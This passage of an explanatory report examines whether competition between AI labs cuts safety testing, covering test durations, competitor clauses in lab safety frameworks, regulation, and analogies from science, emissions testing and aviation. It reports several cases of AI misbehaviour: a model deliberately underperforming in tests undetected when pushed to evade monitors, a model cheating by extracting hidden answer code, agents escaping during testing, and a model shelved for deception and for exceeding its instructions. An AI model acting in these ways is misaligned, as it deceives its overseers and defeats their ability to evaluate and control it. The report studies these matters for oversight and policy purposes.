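| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI gave METR more time for testing in 2025 than in 2024, even though its rivals were catching up. Anthropic gave the UK institute about a week for two models in late 2025 and three working days for the next model. Neither series is long enough to establish a trend, but they show that a lab can give one tester more time while giving its own staff or another group less.

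The periods are short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR first had access to it four weeks before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less can try known attacks and run existing tests, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed. These testers tend to find only the obvious problems.

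Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch. It decided that the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. The short testing period left the public without a result, though Apollo might have needed months rather than one extra week.

A longer testing period has drawbacks for the lab besides a possible delay. Charnock and colleagues point out that the lab's employees must supervise the testers for longer. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the testers assess a different version from the one the lab releases.

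Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios an explanation other than competition for short testing periods and limited access. Labs let outside testers in voluntarily, so the testers have to stay on good terms with them and accept what they offer. Voluntary access lets a lab shorten a test, but the lab would still need a reason to do so, and a rival's launch is one of several possible reasons.

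### Why days are a poor measure

Automated tests can do in hours what would take people years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that tested the model, released in September 2026, on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent. Astra set off roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the model before it. A person who spent ten minutes reviewing each task would need about 9,000 hours, or more than four working years, to finish. A lab that replaces human reviewers with such a system can shorten its schedule and still test more.

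Automation can also produce a lot of weak evidence. According to the same system card, when researchers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Mistakes in the tests also take time to find. OpenAI had configured a test of health questions wrongly, and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after the release.

More access doesn't always help either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, OpenAI let METR read its unedited reasoning and answered questions about the company's practices. METR (2026) still could not reliably measure what the model could do, because the model cheated. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR usually estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure,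 but more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Another week with the same tasks would probably not have closed that gap.

How often a lab releases models also matters. Suppose a lab tests one model a year for 26 weeks, and later releases ten a year and tests each for two weeks. Testing time per model has fallen by 92%, but testing time per year only from 26 weeks to 20. The lab may be about as careful as before if each model is a small change from the last, but two weeks may be far too little for a model that is a large jump.

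Finally, most of these figures measure testing time before a public launch, but OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 while the company was still testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after that incident that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. If he is right, testing that starts a full month before launch could still start too late.

### Models that labs held back

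Labs have also delayed or withheld models when competition should have pushed them to release. In July 2025, a week before the expected launch, OpenAI postponed its first open model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run. AiNews noted that rivals such as Moonshot AI were releasing powerful open models at the time. Altman explained that the company could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. OpenAI had trained a version of the model to be dangerous, to test how much harm a malicious user could do with it, and outside experts spent several weeks reviewing that work, according to OpenAI. It released the model in August.

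The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic released some models with extra safeguards before they had definitive evidence that the safeguards were necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. Such precautions partly make up for short tests, because a lab that assumes the worst about a model has less need to prove how dangerous it is. But they only help against dangers the lab has built safeguards for.

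Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it disclosed Claude Mythos's hacking skills and withheld the model from general release. Selling Mythos widely would have brought in revenue and shown customers that Anthropic was ahead, so the decision is evidence that labs don't always release what they can. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic gave up a lot for safety, because the disclosure also advertised the model's abilities, and keeping a model from the public saves computing power, which labs are short of.

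OpenAI more clearly gave something up when it slowed down in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its agents escaped, the company stopped reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error stage of training) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. New monitoring systems used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models needed to run.

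OpenAI did this although its main rival, Anthropic, had declined to slow down. Anthropic had published a report four days earlier and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff, including Heidecke, had already left. If Freedman is right, competition for staff made OpenAI more careful. The slowdown was brief. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities were "critical", the highest level in its framework. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and released it, with stronger safeguards, 27 days later.

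OpenAI's decision not to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the best counterexample to the claim that competition overrides safety tests. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but confirmed the decision on 28 September. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The tests affected a model only weeks from release, even though OpenAI was otherwise moving very quickly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two related models the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

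Those launches also lowered the commercial cost of the decision, because OpenAI still had a new model to sell. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for the decision as well as a safety one. A harder test would be a model that customers want but that endangers only other people. Mythos is closer to that case, since most victims of a cyberattack would not be Anthropic's customers.

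The race models predict that labs will take less care than they would like, not that they will take none, so none of these decisions refutes them. Without rivals, OpenAI might have paused for two months instead of two weeks. Anthropic, which decided in November 2026 to delay a training run, might also have chosen a longer delay.

By June 2026, some delays were no longer the labs' own choice. Anthropic had withdrawn access to two of its models because of a US Commerce Department directive. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes Altman telling employees that a restricted launch was "not our preferred long term model". Delays that the government asks for don't show how careful a lab would be on its own.

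### Rivals or something else?

Every frontier lab has rivals, so no lab can show how much testing would be done without competition. The next best comparison is between a lab's testing now and in the past, but too much else has changed since GPT-4 to isolate the effect of competition. Models have become more capable, tests have become more expensive, and labs release more often and automate more of the work.

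The available accounts may also be skewed. Most of the people who described cuts were anonymous or had already left. The Post's sources had good reason to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation, but their anonymity makes their accounts hard to check. People are also more likely to contact a journalist when a test goes badly than when it goes well. Labs, meanwhile, have a strong incentive to announce delays that make them look responsible, and testers who depend on a lab's goodwill may complain less than they would like. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

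Several causes could make testing periods shorter, and each would leave somewhat different traces in a lab's records.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Pressure from rivals | Tests shrink when a rival launches or is about to, and recover when the lab is well ahead |
| Shortage of computing power | Testers make fewer attempts when chips are scarce, whatever rivals are doing |
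| Rising cost of tests | The lab drops its most expensive tests and keeps the cheap ones |
| Faster releases | Testing time per model falls, but testing time per year does not |
| Automation | Schedules shorten while the number of attempts rises, and users find no more problems after release than before |

Some evidence supports the middle rows. Testers told Axios that larger tests were becoming too expensive to run and several groups often had to share one connection to a model with a cap on its use. Information about a single unpublished software flaw, which a tester might want for a realistic hacking test, can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

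These causes also overlap. Labs release faster partly because their rivals do, and they run short of chips partly because they compete for customers. Competition is then indirectly responsible, and a study that held release speed and chip supply constant would understate its effect. A lab without rivals would still want to release quickly, because a finished model earns nothing until it is released. The relevant measure for the race models is how much shorter tests are than they would be at that lab.

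A rival's surprise launch offers one way to check whether competition leads a lab to cut safety testing. Altman declared a "code red" in response to Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT from other projects. It released GPT-5.2 in December. Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but that Google was not the reason for its date, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI could check this by comparing the test plan it had before Google's launch with the tests it ran afterwards. If it dropped or shortened tests after the code red, and no change in the model justified doing so, Google's launch would be the most likely reason.

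A delay that applies to every lab would also help show what limits testing. A US order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, down from 90, according to R&D World. Labs can run extra tests during that wait without delaying their launches further. If they run tests they used to skip, the launch date had limited their testing, whether they had set that date because of rivals or ordinary impatience. If they run no more tests than before, the limit is more likely to be money or computing power.

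Labs could publish most of the necessary data without revealing how their models work. For each model, outsiders would need to know the day the final version was ready, the day executives set the launch date, when and how many times the lab attempted each test, and which planned tests it did not run. For GPT-4o, the day executives set the launch date would alone show whether OpenAI chose mid-May before or after Google announced its conference.

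## What do the labs' own rules allow when a rival moves first?

Since April 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model without similar protection. This is a competitor clause, a provision that lets a lab relax its safeguards or commitments because of what rivals do. Such clauses are good evidence that labs expect competition to affect safety, but not that it already has.

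### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The framework's competitor clause applies when another developer creates or releases a model at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.

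OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a kind of capability when a rival moves first, but it must "rigorously confirm" beforehand that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, with information to support that claim.

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. The board can reverse that decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses the labs' safety practices, urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the group.

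Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the advisory group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless release by another company could therefore affect an ordinary decision, to which the three conditions would not apply. The High threshold for biological weapons, however, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so OpenAI can't call its model harmless on the grounds that a competitor's is just as dangerous.

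A lab whose safety requirements are vague has little need for a clause that lets it relax them when a competitor moves first. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's standards are a weak commitment because they don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

Even specific rules can become outdated. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it concluded in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, the framework still required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. During the slowdown described earlier, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2025 clause is probably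 still in force.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy made an exception for other developers' actions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

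In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the overall risk. It would then acknowledge that overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a clause about competitors six months later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

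Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one careful lab paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

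Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep or improve its existing protections against basic chemical and biological weapons. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic lists security and monitoring projects but won't guarantee a level of safety on its own.

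An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates an obligation:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its close competitors are all careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it does.
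- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic has no obligation to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the dangerous case in the race models. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken.

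The first two obligations also depend on a narrow definition of "highly capable". A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. A model also meets it if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because AI is automating the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this second test refers to the overall pace of progress, so it would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles cancelled the gain.

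The table compares the two frameworks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | No clear evidence that Anthropic is well ahead, or that all close rivals are careful |
| What the lab may relax | Its safeguards for that kind of capability | Its recommendations for the industry, which it need not meet alone |
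| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| What it must publish | The change, and information showing that it is still safer than the rival | How it compares with rivals, how this affected its decision, any benefits of continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation |
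| Remaining floor | More protection than the rival, and no meaningful increase in overall risk | Existing protections against basic weapons; no guaranteed level for AI that automates research |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management, helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic's approval rules are stricter than OpenAI's, because its chief executive needs the consent of two other bodies to rely heavily on a comparison with rivals. Anthropic may redact parts of its published reports but must disclose that it has done so.

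Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under the two frameworks. OpenAI's normal requirements still apply if it can't establish how careful a rival is, but Anthropic has no obligation to wait if it can't establish how careful or how advanced its rivals are. Labs keep their best models and much of their safety work private, so Anthropic will often lack the evidence that would require it to wait.

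### Google, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among twelve companies with published safety frameworks. These three companies' frameworks have been less explicit than OpenAI's about the influence of rivals.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless other labs adopted them too. Google warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what those labs did. This caveat was broader than OpenAI's clause, since Google didn't have to confirm a specific release, announce a change or stay safer than the rival. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the stronger security standard but found the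 new governance section thin, with decisions still left to internal judgment and little outside accountability.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Once a competitor had released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta's model would no longer be unique in this way, so the rule could stop applying even if Meta hadn't changed it.

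xAI's framework of August 2025 relied on a general weighing of benefits and risks. It allowed xAI to release a model with dangerous hacking skills if the model would help defenders more than attackers. A rival's release could affect that calculation, for example if attackers already had an equivalent tool and defenders did not.

### Two labs with the same clause

Suppose labs A and B have each promised to block 99% of dangerous requests, and each has a clause like OpenAI's. A third lab, C, releases an equally capable model that blocks only 90%. The release triggers both clauses. A and B each lower their standard to 91%, which is still more protective than C's.

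If each lab receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year, A and B used to let through 10 each and now let through 90 each. A's filter still makes a difference, even though A might argue that anyone it refuses can go to C. Suppose everyone it refuses does go to C, and C's filter catches 90% of them. Of A's original 1,000 requests, 10 would have succeeded at A and 99 at C under the old standard, for a total of 109. Under the new one, 90 succeed at A and 91 at C, for a total of 181, or 72 more.

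A's argument is fully correct only if C blocks nothing, so that all 1,000 requests succeed whatever A does. But in that case the clause's floor is almost worthless too, because A could block just 1% of requests and still be more protective than C.

The condition about overall risk doesn't solve the problem if each lab applies it separately. After C's release, the total is 318 successes, including 100 among C's own users. If A relaxes its filter, the total rises by 23%, to 390. If B then does the same, it rises by another 18%, to 462. If both labs regard any increase below 25% as not "meaningful", both would go ahead, and together they would raise the total by 45%.

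Mistakes about rivals can push standards down further. With accurate information, A and B would stay at 91%. But each might underestimate the other's filter by two points, perhaps because it can't see the other's back-up monitoring. A would then think B blocks 89% and lower its own rate to 90%. B would think A now blocks 88% and lower its own rate to 89%. Each would believe it was the safer of the two, and the process could continue with no further release by C. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is meant to prevent this, but a lab can confirm only what its rival lets it see.

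### Is a promise to stop alone worth keeping?

Defenders of the clauses argue that a lab that stops alone only gives the lead to less careful rivals. This argument is strongest when the lab is much safer than its competitors and they wouldn't slow down in response. Gan's model gives some reason to doubt the second condition, since a lab that slowed down alone still achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a common limit. The first condition is hard for a lab to judge impartially, and if every lab thinks it is the careful one, they all have a reason to keep going.

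Dropping an unconditional promise may also do little harm if nobody believed it. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's 2026 changes, argues that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic gave up a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. If a lab can drop such a commitment once it becomes inconvenient, its rivals and the public have less reason to rely on the next one.

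Critics also see competitor clauses as a signal to every lab that the others will weaken their safeguards if it does. A lab that wants to cut safeguards then no longer has to fear being the only one to do so, and each cut gives the others an excuse to make their own. OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune.

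The same signal could, however, discourage labs from being the first to cut safety measures. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab gains by going fast only while its rival stays careful, so a lab that expects a quick response may prefer not to start. This works only if the response is fast and fairly certain, but OpenAI says only that it "could" adjust its requirements. The signal also would not deter a rival that never intended to be careful.

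A lab's rules can instead reward rivals for being careful. In its second obligation, Anthropic promises more safety if its competitors provide it too. OpenAI goes further in its stop-and-assist clause, promising to help a rival. Anthropic's version depends on labs showing each other what they are doing, because each needs evidence of the others' care to reciprocate. It also requires all the relevant competitors to be careful, so one secretive lab can prevent it from taking effect.

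### How far the law limits changes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A lab can change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum level of safeguards. A lab that uses a competitor clause in its framework is still complying with the framework, and a lab without such a clause can add one.

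The law gives a lab thirty days to explain a change to its framework. A lab could therefore loosen its framework and release a model before explaining the change, although the law also requires a report on the model at release. OpenAI released Astra less than thirty days after its first warning about the model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes at the revenue reported for July 2026.

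OpenAI also leaves its competitor clause out of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate document. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI's framework requires further safeguards before deployment, with no exception for rivals. OpenAI could therefore invoke its clause without amending the framework, as long as it still judged the remaining risk acceptable. It couldn't safely keep that secret, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

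The EU code puts more pressure on the decision to go ahead with a model. Labs that sign it agree to proceed only if they find the model's systemic risks acceptable, and they must justify that finding to the EU's AI Office. A rival's carelessness would be a weak justification, because it doesn't make a lab's own model less dangerous. But each lab writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could try to revise them after a rival's release. Regulators would then have to challenge the new criteria. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, so if it loosened its rules, the Commission would have to rely on the more general duties in the Act.

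## Does competition generally lower safety, or can it raise it?

Competition usually improves the qualities that customers notice and want, but it can make others worse. Researchers can't measure this cleanly in AI because every frontier lab has rivals. But economists have compared people facing strong and weak competition in protein research and car inspection, and evidence from aviation shows how financial pressure can affect safety. These findings help predict which parts of a lab's safety process competition would weaken and which it might strengthen.

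### Scientists in a hurry

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each one first. The biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives every structure objective quality scores. For each of 20,434 structures that were the first of their kind, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations it would attract, using only what scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein.

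They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Teams raced each other on about 10% of the promising proteins and 6% of the others. Scientists finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Promising proteins might just be harder to solve. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups had less reason to race, since they published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but much less steeply. The difference suggests that competition alone lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly a drop from the 50th percentile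 to the 34th.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists each imagined a project. Those who read that a rival team was probably doing the same work planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. Yet the first group planned only 3.4% fewer checks from a list of six tasks, such as repeating key experiments. People may exaggerate their own care in a survey, but if the answers are roughly right, scientists can cut their time by a third, keep almost every check and still produce worse work. Similarly, an AI lab that rushes could complete every test in its safety framework and still do worse safety work.

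Winning these races brings a fairly modest advantage. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. This fits the models in which labs rush to gain only a partial advantage.

Rushing let other scientists use the structures sooner, and later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. But those teams usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on this follow-up work since 1971.

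### When customers want leniency

Unlike scientists, who benefit from better protein structures, drivers often want a vehicle emissions test to pass a car that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most of the stations were private garages, dealers and petrol stations. The state fixed the price of a test, so they couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but they could let a dirty car pass. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a loyal customer's repairs were worth far more than the test fee.

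Bennett and colleagues found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after accounting for the area and each car's model, age and mileage. That is nine extra passes per 10,000 tests, about 700 of which normally ended in failure. Stations had 1.6 nearby rivals on average, so this small effect amounts to roughly 40,000 extra passes over the four years. The first rival had about three times the average effect per rival.

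Busy areas differ from quiet ones in other ways, but the details suggest that stations cheated to attract customers. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch stations, got no extra leniency either. The effect was strongest at new stations, which had to win customers from established ones.

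Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran. Researchers who analysed more reliable emissions data found more cheating where carmakers faced fiercer competition, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. As with the garages, most of the harm fell on people who were neither buyer nor seller.

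### Airlines, profits and deregulation

Airlines have stronger reasons than garages to be careful, because their carelessness harms their own passengers and crew first. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether financial trouble still made them less safe. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical amount of variation, its accident rate the following year was 7.4% lower. For an average airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

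This estimate is imprecise, but it became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. The link is therefore unlikely to exist just because well-managed airlines were both more profitable and safer. It was clearest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. She suggests that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines found it easier to finance safety in bad years.

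Rose measured profits rather than competition, but competition could reduce safety by reducing profits. In 1978 the United States deregulated the airline business but kept its safety rules, and Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the average number of fatal accidents fell from 6.3 a year under regulation to 3.8 a year after deregulation. That drop doesn't show that competition made flying safer, because Rose's estimates imply that accident rates were falling by about 7% a year throughout the period. But competition on fares did not visibly interrupt the improvement while safety inspectors were still at work.

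If AI labs resemble airlines, a shortage of money may endanger safety more than the number of rivals does. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised their suppliers so much money that a fall in revenue could force them to cut safety work, even if no competitor had released anything new.

### Pressure from a rival's airliner

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. A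 Boeing engineer had raised concerns about this design during development.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus' new A320neo led Boeing to make extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX project on schedule, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not stop the project. Its managers overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing", Axios reported. An inspector general found that Boeing had failed to submit documents about a change that made the software much more powerful, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the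 software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

Other official findings were less damning. The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, although the FAA's guidance had weaknesses (HSToday). Two senior House Republicans also stressed that the FAA had followed its process (AJOT). The inspector general did find evidence of undue pressure on Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf, but none of it related directly to the MAX (Insurance Journal, 2020). These findings are compatible with the committee's, because a company can follow a process that has gaps. The committee itself argued that two crashes of an aircraft that met the rules proved the rules inadequate.

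The MAX shows that pressure from a rival's product can affect engineering decisions even in a heavily regulated industry with only two large competitors, where a failure is very costly to the company. But one case can't show how often this happens. The committee investigated the MAX because it crashed, while aircraft developed under similar pressure that flew safely never got the same scrutiny. Airbus had a strong rival too, so competition can't fully explain Boeing's mistakes.

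### How competition can raise safety

Competition lets customers who recognize poor quality punish it by switching to a rival. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets kept more goods in stock when they had more competitors, though studies of factories and other retailers found the opposite.

Safety can attract customers in the same way. Rose points out that a safer airline may be able to charge higher fares, pay lower insurance premiums and hire staff for lower wages. Passengers, employees and insurers all have good reason to watch how careful an airline is, if only to protect their own lives or money. An accident can drive passengers to the airline's competitors.

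Some of these pressures already affect AI labs. OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because customers dislike deceptive agents. A monopolist could have released the model with less fear of losing business. Researchers who think their employer is reckless can also leave for a rival.

Insurance has less influence on the largest risks. An insurer can charge a careless lab more to cover ordinary accidents, which gives careful labs a cost advantage. But no premium can fully reflect a loss the insurer could not pay, and Anthropic warns of accidents that large in its prospectus.

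### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy relies on competition to spread good practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes three ways it can work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Talented staff are attracted to responsible practices, which pushes competitors to adopt similar ones. When a lab publishes detailed risk analyses, the public can oversee the industry better.

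Amodei's most specific example is recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

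This mechanism is plausible because specialists are scarce and can judge a lab's practices better than most customers can. But the evidence for it comes from Amodei, who heads the company that benefits from it. He names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Recruits can also judge only what they can see from outside, so they are more likely to ask about a published policy than about how many times the lab repeated a test.

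Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that spread. Only Anthropic had one in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by 2025. This fits Amodei's theory, but governments were also asking for such policies at summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the spread was due to rivals rather than governments.

Weaker rules can spread in the same way, because labs that watch each other closely can copy exceptions as easily as safeguards. For example, OpenAI's competitor clause followed a similar exception at Anthropic.

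Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, which can do more to raise the others' safety standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A careful lab that moves fast to stay in the lead gives its rivals a reason to hurry too. It does good overall only if the care it spreads reduces the danger by more than the extra speed adds. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the approach, but he also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and now wants laws that would limit the speed of AI development.

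### Which parts of AI safety are most exposed

Customers soon notice when a coding agent deletes their files or a chatbot invents facts, so competition should make models more reliable in everyday use. But customers can't see how well a lab protects its models from thieves, or how thoroughly it checked whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Publishing test results would help only if customers acted on them. The quality scores in the Protein Data Bank are public, but scientists still rushed their work because being first brought them more citations.

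Safety filters, like emissions tests, protect outsiders but somewhat inconvenience customers. If a model refuses a security researcher's harmless request, the researcher may try another lab's model, while the future victim of a cyberattack may not be a customer of either lab. If AI customers behave like New York's drivers, the pressure to loosen filters will come mostly from those who can switch easily, such as developers who use several models through one marketplace. Companies that have built one lab's tools into their own systems would exert less pressure. Labs trying to win customers from the leaders would have the strongest reason to be lenient.

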